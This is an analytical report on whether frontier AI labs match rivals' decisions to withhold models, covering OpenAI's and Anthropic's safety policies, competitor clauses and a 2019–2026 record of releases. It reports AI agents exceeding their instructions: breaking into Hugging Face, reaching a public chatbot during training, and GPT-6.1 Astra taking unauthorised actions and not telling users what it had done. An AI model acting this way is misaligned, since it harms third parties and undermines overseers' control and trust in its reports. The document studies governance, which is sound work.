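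Gan treats a follower's own research and diffusion as separate, but chip restrictions may reduce both. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, since a lab needs compute to train on what it has collected. If so, Gan's model understates both how much the restrictions slow a follower and how much a follower gains from acquiring more chips, because more chips also let it make better use of what it copies.

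### Automated research and widening leads

All of these calculations take the follower's lag as given, but AI models that do AI research could change it. If a leader's model speeds up work on the next model, the leader gets further ahead of a rival with a weaker model. Even if the lag in months stayed the same, the gap in capability would widen.

In Gan's scenario, a six-month lag becomes a much larger capability gap as research speeds up. The scenario covers the 18 months from a model that automates machine-learning engineering, scored 0, to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, scored 1. Research becomes ten times as productive over that period, so the leader covers half the scale in the last three months. At the start, a follower six months behind trails by about 0.06. If it were still six months behind when the leader reached 1, it would be at about 0.29, a gap of about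 0.71.

The American research organisation RAND describes a broader version of this process, in which better AI brings wider use and more money to reinvest, until rivals can no longer catch up. For that to happen, each round of improvement has to make the next one come at least as fast, and the leader has to keep most of the benefit to itself.

So far, public scores show neither. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a roughly steady rate since speeding up in 2024. The lead also kept passing between companies in 2026, whereas a leader with a self-sustaining advantage should have held it for longer each time. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic could also come from extra staff and chips, and one doubling doesn't show that another will follow.

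If automated research were widening the gap, public scores would be slow to show it. One sign that it is widening is that open-weight models have fallen further behind on private benchmarks since early 2025. But automated research may not be the cause, because distillation could produce the same pattern if it improves followers' scores on familiar kinds of test more than their general ability.

Rivals are also automating their own work. AI generates half of the new code at Google, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), and a follower with no strong model of its own can buy access to another lab's. This limits how far ahead a leader can get while it sells access to its best model. If the leader withholds that model but keeps using it for its own research, followers have to work with a weaker one.

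## Why labs withhold models or release them

Estimates of a follower's lag and catch-up time show when it could release an equivalent model. Whether it does depends on what it gains and loses by waiting and on what it has promised. Some reasons for holding a model back, such as the harm attackers could do with it, apply to any lab that reaches the same capability. Others, such as unfinished safeguards, may apply to only one lab. Rivals are more likely to show matching restraint, meaning that they also hold back at a comparable capability, when they share the leader's reasons.

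### Danger and unfinished safeguards

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview mainly because it feared misuse. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. But in the system card, Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had trained, meaning the one that came closest to behaving as intended, and thought the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even after a general release. The model's hacking ability alone was enough for Anthropic to hold it back. Any rival whose model acquires that ability faces the same danger, but may judge it differently.

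Labs may also withhold a model because it behaves unreliably, but this only partly solves the problem, since a model that exceeds its instructions can also do damage inside the company. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of Mythos Preview might harm internal systems before letting staff use it widely, the first time the company had done this. OpenAI had to go further and pause training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that cites TechCrunch, links that pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent got access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

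A lab may also hold a model back because its safeguards are not ready. OpenAI gives this reason for GPT-6.1 Astra in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers, and accepts that this slows releases. Withholding for this reason should end once the safeguards work. Anthropic planned from the start to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to develop safeguards for later public models. But a rival may already have adequate safeguards, or think it does, so a leader that needs more time shouldn't count on others to wait.

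### Money, chips and rivals

A lab loses less by withholding a model that is expensive to run, because the same chips can serve other models. Mythos Preview's high price per token suggests that it was expensive to serve, but Anthropic cited hacking, not cost, to explain its decision. The computing power needed for safeguards is better documented. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it, which leaves five-sixths of a fixed number of chips for the model itself. Withholding a model avoids only part of this monitoring, because OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use.

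Revenue is a reason to release models, and a listed company has to explain lost sales to its shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price of $83 within weeks of its listing in November, while the company was holding back new frontier models. They were near $99 on 30 November, the day Amodei set out his plan. Many things move a share price, so these figures can't show what investors think of holding models back.

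Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes accepts a short-term cost to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances leave it no choice. OpenAI also says that its tighter security since July has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

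A lab may also release models because it believes that leading the field lets it make AI safer. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who cites an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this has a reason to keep up with rivals even when extra revenue matters little to it. But Amodei accepts that a lab can set an example from second or joint first place, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

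Fear of distillation is a reason to withhold a model or restrict who can buy it. Anthropic gave no indication in explaining its Mythos decision that this was more than an additional motive. It is also a weak reason to expect other labs to do the same, because a lab that made much of its progress by copying others has less to protect.

A lab loses less by withholding a model if it can still use the model for internal research, as Anthropic did with Model 2, because it gets some return on its training costs. It loses more if it also restricts internal use. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Amodei also recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones, though Anthropic has committed to only 14 days. One likely reason for the difference is that a delay sets a lab back less against its rivals when they accept the same delay.

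### Staff, governments and the law

Employees can press a lab to withhold a model or release it, and they can also carry practices from one lab to another. Amodei argues that rivals copy practices that are popular with recruits. Mowshowitz objects that some candidates may praise a practice only to show that they would fit in, which would make rivals overestimate how much it helps with hiring. Staff also need information before they can object. Until July, Anthropic shared its full internal risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises the full version to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted one.

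Governments can test a model early and ask a lab to hold it back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government organisations for testing, though it presented the decision to withhold the model as its own. A private request restrains only the lab that receives it, but a federal law for blocking releases could restrain any American lab with a comparable model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's draft of such a law. Under the draft, the US Commerce Department could ask a court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Calvin thinks the draft would make blocking a model extremely hard.

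Existing laws affect what labs document more directly than which models they release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risk of penalties gives a lab a reason to hold back a model that might break a rule, but if a law binds the lab to its published promises, it also has a reason to promise less.

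### The charge that withholding is publicity

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Customers, recruits and investors hear that the lab is ahead, and the public can't test the claim. There is reason to suspect that Mythos Preview was withheld partly for publicity, because GPT-5.5 came close to it on several hacking tests within weeks.

In answering Calvin's criticism, Amodei listed choices that he said involved sacrifices by Anthropic, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for any of them. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices involved sacrifices and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he suspects that other considerations forced some of them.

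A desire for publicity explains Anthropic's announcement better than the delay, though Anthropic may have welcomed the attention. It could have published the same test results and sold the model that day, getting much of the attention without losing four months of sales. If publicity were the main motive, rivals would be less likely to hold back similar models, because the second lab to announce one would get less attention.

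### What OpenAI's policy requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and defines two levels of capability in each area. A model reaches the High level in hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

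A model at the Critical level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whatever its release plans, and promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. The High level can lead OpenAI to withhold a model from release.

OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had already objected that the company hadn't worked out how to respond to that level. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical. The company was still revising the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite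 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. In late September, it was still working on a framework for its new training rules, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The 2025 text contains OpenAI's competitor clause, a passage that lets the company change its safeguards because of what a rival does. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own requirements in that area if it meets these conditions:

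- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not require public notice of that judgement. A rival's careless release could therefore make the committee more willing to approve a model without any formal change to the safeguards.

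### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and for automated research. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans and the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk analysis is adequate and whether to go ahead.

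The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, and Anthropic says the policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. A rival could not have predicted that decision by studying the policy.

Anthropic makes its firmest promises to delay in an appendix on competitors. The first two promises apply only to what it calls "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

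| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
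| There is strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies if a careless competitor is close behind. That situation is quite likely, given how quickly other companies have beaten past records on the ECI. Anthropic could still pause and says it would strongly consider doing so, but its rivals can't treat that as a commitment.

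The appendix may soon matter. METR found a doubling of pace at Anthropic, which resembles the second test for a highly capable model. But Anthropic compares progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models, so METR's result does not establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

These clauses bind only the two companies that wrote them. To predict what Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI will do, a leader would have to check when each company's framework calls for withholding a model and whether it lets the company loosen its safeguards in response to a competitor's behaviour.

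### When an equivalent model is already available

Competitor clauses are based on the marginal-risk argument. If people can already get an equivalent model elsewhere, one more release adds little harm, and a lab that holds back gives up sales without making anyone safer.

A lab's stricter safeguards can prevent misuse even when an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is available to everyone, as long as some people don't switch to it. Suppose 5 of every 100 people who try to misuse lab A's model succeed, compared with 30 of every 100 for lab B's. If half of the people who want to misuse A's model switch to B's and half stay, 17.5 in 100 succeed overall, the average of 5 and 30. If A relaxed its safeguards to B's level, 30 in 100 would succeed, so A's stricter safeguards prevent 12.5 successes per 100 people. If everyone switched to B's model, 30 in 100 would succeed whatever A did.

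The argument also depends on C's safeguards staying fixed. Suppose A and B relax their safeguards until 30 people in 100 succeed with their models too. C no longer stands out as the least careful lab, so it may drop another safeguard that annoys its customers, raising the success rate with its model to 40 in 100. If A and B then use the same argument to match C again, each lab can say at each step that its own change made little difference, but the success rate with A's model will have risen from 5 in 100 to 40.

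Requiring A to prove that C's model is equivalent to its own would stop A from relaxing its safeguards too early. If C's model is four months behind and can't yet do the dangerous work, C's weak safeguards don't justify weakening A's. Once C has caught up, A can prove equivalence and relax its safeguards.

Public notice gives customers and regulators a chance to object to A's decision, and it may embarrass C by drawing attention to its weak safeguards. But B also learns from the notice that A has relaxed its safeguards, which may encourage further relaxation unless other rules limit it.

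OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer prevents a slide in safeguards if all three labs adopt it, because C, the least careful, would have no laxer lab to follow. But if C has no such rule, A and B can weaken their safeguards as C does, as long as they stay slightly stricter. They could let 29 people in 100 succeed when C lets 30 succeed, and 39 when C lets 40.

A fixed limit on how far safeguards may weaken would stop that. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is close to such a limit. In the example where half the people switch, A could not honestly claim to meet it, because relaxing would add 12.5 successes per 100 people. A lab could still weaken its safeguards through several steps, each too small to count as meaningful, unless it compared every proposal with its original safeguards.

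OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed baselines to measure some dangerous capabilities. To decide whether a model reaches its High level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares the model's help to that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical or biological weapons gives a world with only the AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A rival's release therefore can't make a model look less dangerous on these tests, although it can still affect what the lab does about the danger.

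### Who judges how close rivals are

OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival has already done, so an estimate of when the rival will catch up can't trigger it. Anthropic's promises to delay do depend on such estimates, but its policy defines neither "soon" nor "a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic and a careful competitor each have a highly capable model, and a careless competitor is eight months behind. If "soon" means within six months, the careless lab doesn't count, and Anthropic must match the careful one or delay. If "soon" means within a year, the careless lab counts and the commitment no longer applies.

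Uncertainty also tends to release Anthropic from its promises. The first promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, and such evidence is hard to get because rivals have unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Similarly, OpenAI says it paused training without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom.

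Anthropic's own experts draft its risk reports. If overall risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic relies partly on the marginal-risk argument, the report must compare Anthropic's present and future models with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. These rules make it harder for executives to justify a release by pointing to rivals, but everyone who must approve the report is part of Anthropic's own governance.

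Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, though the trust can also request one. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may receive the report up to a week after the board and trust do, so the company could act before they finish, though it hopes reviews will finish earlier. Reviewers can check Anthropic's reasoning about competitors, but the policy doesn't give them access to competitors' unreleased models.

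At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The group may consult independent experts but doesn't have to. It relies on public evidence about rivals' safeguards, so a rival with strong but unpublished safeguards could look careless.

Common rules could reduce the need for such guesses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have proposed shared capability limits that companies could exceed only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They want to avoid putting more careful companies at a competitive disadvantage. Their proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits, and without enforcement a lab would still have to judge whether its rivals were complying.

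### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the company's safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if this happened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

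Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with risk reports, public goals and promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic said that total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if it stopped while less careful labs continued, those labs would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but said it wanted to prepare for it.

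Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had committed to pausing even if others did not, and said that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. On this view, the new text more accurately describes what the company would do under competitive pressure.

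Critics replied that the old text was clear. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post argued that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on others, it could have said so in the policy, and that making the promise conditional was therefore a massive change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had largely replaced firm barriers to release with its own judgement of whether its arguments were reasonable. But he credited the company with honesty, and thought it better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later.

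Both sides are partly right. Anthropic promised a pause in the old text, but it could rewrite that text whenever the promise became too burdensome. Rivals could therefore never fully rely on it, though breaking an unconditional promise would have embarrassed the company more than using an exception does. Rivals can learn more from the new text about how their own behaviour affects Anthropic's, but it contains no promise of delay when competition is most intense.

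In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model, although by its own account no safety incident had forced it to, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay supports the defenders on one point. The critics' main concern remains, because a competitor deciding in October whether to slow down could not have known from the policy that Anthropic would do the same.

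## What rivals did after a lab held back, 2019 to 2026

Written policies don't settle whether a lab will match a rival's restraint, so past conduct matters. The record is short, with one well-known case from 2019 and several from 2026. Nearly all began at Anthropic or OpenAI. The table shows what other developers did after each announcement and how long they took.

| What a lab held back | Stated reason | What others did next |
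|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: full GPT-2, February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Two recent graduates published a copy after six months |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Hacking | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after 16 days; Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters after nearly five months |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, 9 June | Hacking and biology | Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after 11 weeks; OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with hacking limits after 12 weeks |
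| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, 3 September | Critical hacking rating | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 after 19 days; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access after 27 days |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models (a pause), late September | Agents exceeding their instructions | Anthropic disclosed a training delay about a month later; Google kept releasing models |
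| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Exceeding its instructions | Google announced Argon after two days; Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 after six weeks |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models, 30 November | Detection of misuse not good enough | OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits the same day |

### GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 could turn a one-sentence prompt into a passable news story. The company published only the smallest of four versions in February 2019, then larger ones in May and August. This staged release gave OpenAI time to look for misuse before it published the full model in November, almost nine months after the first version.

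By then, outsiders had trained their own copies. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he would publish his, but decided against it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published theirs in August and put the training cost at about $50,000.

Leahy's change of mind is the clearest sign of influence in the record, because he had announced the opposite plan and publicly explained why he dropped it. But a copy still appeared. If five groups can each build a copy, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding it back, the chance that all five do so is only 33%.

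Far fewer developers could build a frontier model in 2026, which should make it easier for all of them to hold back, but each gives up far more by waiting than a student does.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April but reserved a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted security users. OpenAI therefore restricted only some hacking abilities, while Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview off the market.

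OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI would refuse to match Anthropic. GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so OpenAI could have agreed with Anthropic's decision and still thought its own model safe to sell. OpenAI also had little time to change a launch that was probably well advanced.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to wait. A week before GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. Anthropic was withholding its best model while competing for customers with its second best, so any rival that held back would have lost sales to Anthropic.

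Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to test safeguards against hacking, and said the lessons would help it release Mythos-class models broadly. In June it broadly released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes filters that check each request to Fable 5 for hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. If a filter flags a request, the system either refuses it or passes it to a weaker model. Selected partners could use Mythos 5, the same model without those filters.

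That arrangement was close to what OpenAI had done in April. Anthropic may have adopted it because its safeguards were ready, as it had planned, or because GPT-5.5 was winning customers. Either way, their release policies became more alike because Anthropic loosened its restrictions, so similar policies don't always mean that a rival has followed the more cautious lab.

Some of Fable 5's limits also protected Anthropic's lead. At first, Anthropic made the model give worse answers to requests about building advanced AI and didn't tell users. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon agreed to notify users whenever the limit applied. OpenAI or Google could see such a limit as an attempt to slow them down, and would have little reason to copy it as a safety measure.

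### Astra and the autumn releases

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with a similar split. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and restricted initial access to it. Within six months of the Mythos announcement, all three leading closed labs had limited access to a new model in some way.

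OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models but was more likely to take unauthorised actions.

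An agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, and few companies want one, so OpenAI had reason to hold the model back whatever Anthropic had done. Withholding it also did not stop OpenAI's other releases, as it later released GPT-6.1 Sol.

Google didn't slow its releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, though the exact count is uncertain because the site mostly reposts material from elsewhere. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as a public version and a restricted one.

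Chinese developers also kept releasing models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi were among the companies behind the 16 launches in September that NDTV reports. These launches show that OpenAI's restrictions on Astra didn't lead to a general halt, but the count doesn't show how many of the models were open-weight or how many came near the frontier.

### The training pauses

OpenAI announced its training pause in the last week of September, days before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Siasat Daily, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI gave no restart date, which makes it hard for a rival to plan a pause of the same length.

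Anthropic said in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" chosen to delay training a new base model by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches. It therefore made the decision at most a few weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and possibly before it. Anthropic wanted to better protect its model's parameters from theft, whereas OpenAI was responding to agents that had exceeded their instructions.

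OpenAI may still have influenced Anthropic through its accidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) says he wants the industry to slow down because AI is speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. He urges every frontier company to act as if the July incident had happened to them. He wrote this about two weeks before OpenAI's September pause, so the pause can't have persuaded him.

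The Tech Trenches post points out that Anthropic kept releasing products during its supposed slowdown, but the slowdown may still have been real. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the delay applies to the next generation of models, not to those already on sale. A model released in November had finished its main training some time earlier, so any effect on releases should appear well into 2027.

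For the same reason, Google's autumn releases don't prove that it kept training at full speed. An outsider would need to know when its training runs started and how much computing power they used.

### Promises and what came of them

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, democratic countries would coordinate on the pace of development. Third, those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei says "pacing" does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match it.

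Anthropic announced after 33 days that it had begun to keep the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

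Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could say.

OpenAI took 65 days and delivered less. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each to study a particular question. Apollo, for example, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people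 and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme is welcome but doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an assessor who needs approval to speak to most colleagues doesn't have an employee's access. Still, within ten weeks OpenAI had moved some way towards a practice Anthropic announced first. This is the best support in the record for Amodei's view that rivals copy responsible practices, though a lab gives up much less by admitting inspectors than by forgoing months of sales.

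Meta's conduct was more cautious than its public position. On 15 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A leader that relied only on Zuckerberg's position on an industry slowdown would have missed that Meta was already holding a model back.

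Two weeks later, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but doing so doesn't commit a lab to hold anything back. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since cited the accord when announcing their outside auditors or evaluators.

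OpenAI's autumn proposals come closer to a promise of matching restraint. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor their models. He named no first limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman and Brockman made a similar proposal on 30 November, in which the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

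Both proposals would measure progress partly by perplexity, but perplexity per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and each has a total prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, of 100. If one divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 150, the first scores 0.80 per token and the second 0.67. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the second model would appear to have passed that point while the first was still well short of it. Averaging the error over characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

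Nobody can keep or break such a limit until developers agree on a number. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which suggests it didn't expect rivals to match a pause voluntarily.

### Access, duration and speed

Labs have been far more alike in limiting access to models than in how long they keep them from the public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all came to use some form of limited access. But Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks after announcing the first one, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with no comparable wait. A leader that looked only at the restricted versions would overestimate its rivals' caution.

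Z.ai also limited GLM-5.3 to selected partners during two weeks of tests, but it couldn't restore that limit once it had published the parameters.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training in the autumn, for different reasons and at different stages of development. METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model improves by trial and error. METR's assignment suggests that OpenAI had restarted such training by mid-November or soon would, although METR could instead be studying an earlier run.

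### Did anyone follow the leader?

Two labs may hold back similar models because one is following the other, or because both face the same danger, sell to the same cautious customers or answer to the same government. Suppose a lab that copies its rivals would restrict a strong hacking model 80% of the time, and a lab that looks only at its own test results would do so just as often. If a lab then restricts such a model, we can't tell from the restriction which kind of lab it is.

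A change of plan is much more informative, especially if the lab explains it, as Leahy did in 2019. In 2026, no company in the table said it had dropped a planned release because a rival held back.

A lab's earlier commitments can also explain why it restricts a model. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for models with dangerous hacking abilities a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Once OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical, its own rules were enough to explain the restrictions, though Anthropic's example may have made them easier to defend to customers.

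If a leader holds back a model because of a fault specific to that model, a rival that simply copies the leader should hold back too, but a rival acting on its own risks need not. The closest example is GPT-6.1 Astra. Google and Anthropic both released new models within the next two months, which counts against simple copying. This would be a better test if outsiders knew whether those models had the same fault.

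Matching details that the danger doesn't explain are another sign that one lab is responding to another. Any lab with a strong hacking model might restrict its hacking abilities, but it wouldn't need to promise evaluators "employee-like access." Altman made that promise on the same day as Amodei, in nearly the same words, so he was almost certainly responding to Anthropic.

OpenAI's reasons for then carrying out part of the promise are less clear. ITPro attributes the programme to political pressure, and California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face incident and what the state described as some 80 failures of control. Mowshowitz says that nobody was forcing OpenAI. The company said only that the work supported its commitments under the voluntary accord. Pressure from the state and the wish to keep up with Anthropic could both have played a part. The public statements don't show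 how much each mattered, but the lawsuit might if it brings internal messages into court.

Trump signed the accord but called fears about AI a "hoax", according to CBS News. In November the Democrats won control of Congress, which made new AI rules more likely. American labs may therefore have shown restraint partly to influence the laws they expected, which would make their behavior look alike even if none cared what the others did.

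Chinese developers offer a useful comparison because they face similar dangers under a different government. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for two weeks, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for nine. GLM-5.3 was weaker at complete attacks, which could justify some of the difference, but the size of the gap suggests that a developer's business model or government, as well as the danger, affects how long it restricts a model.

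### Why the record gives a weak base rate

The four limited or withheld releases between April and September 2026 seem like a place to start in estimating how often rivals match a lab that holds back. One test is whether another leading closed lab restricted a comparable model within three months. The Fable 5 split passes because Astra followed it, and Astra passes if Argon, which came next, counts as comparable. Mythos Preview fails if restricting only the specialised version of GPT-5.5 isn't enough, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra has no clear match.

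Two of the four cases count as matches, a rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 93%. Counting GPT-5.5 as a match would raise the rate to 75%, and rejecting Argon would lower it to 25%. Reasonable people could disagree about either case, so the rate depends almost as much on how a match is defined as on the evidence.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the four cases are not independent. They involve three companies over six months, and the July break-in at Hugging Face affected how all three thought about risk. A new president, a large accident or a change in the labs' ranking could alter several decisions at once. The GPT-2 case adds little evidence, because the people who copied it were students and graduates with no business at stake.

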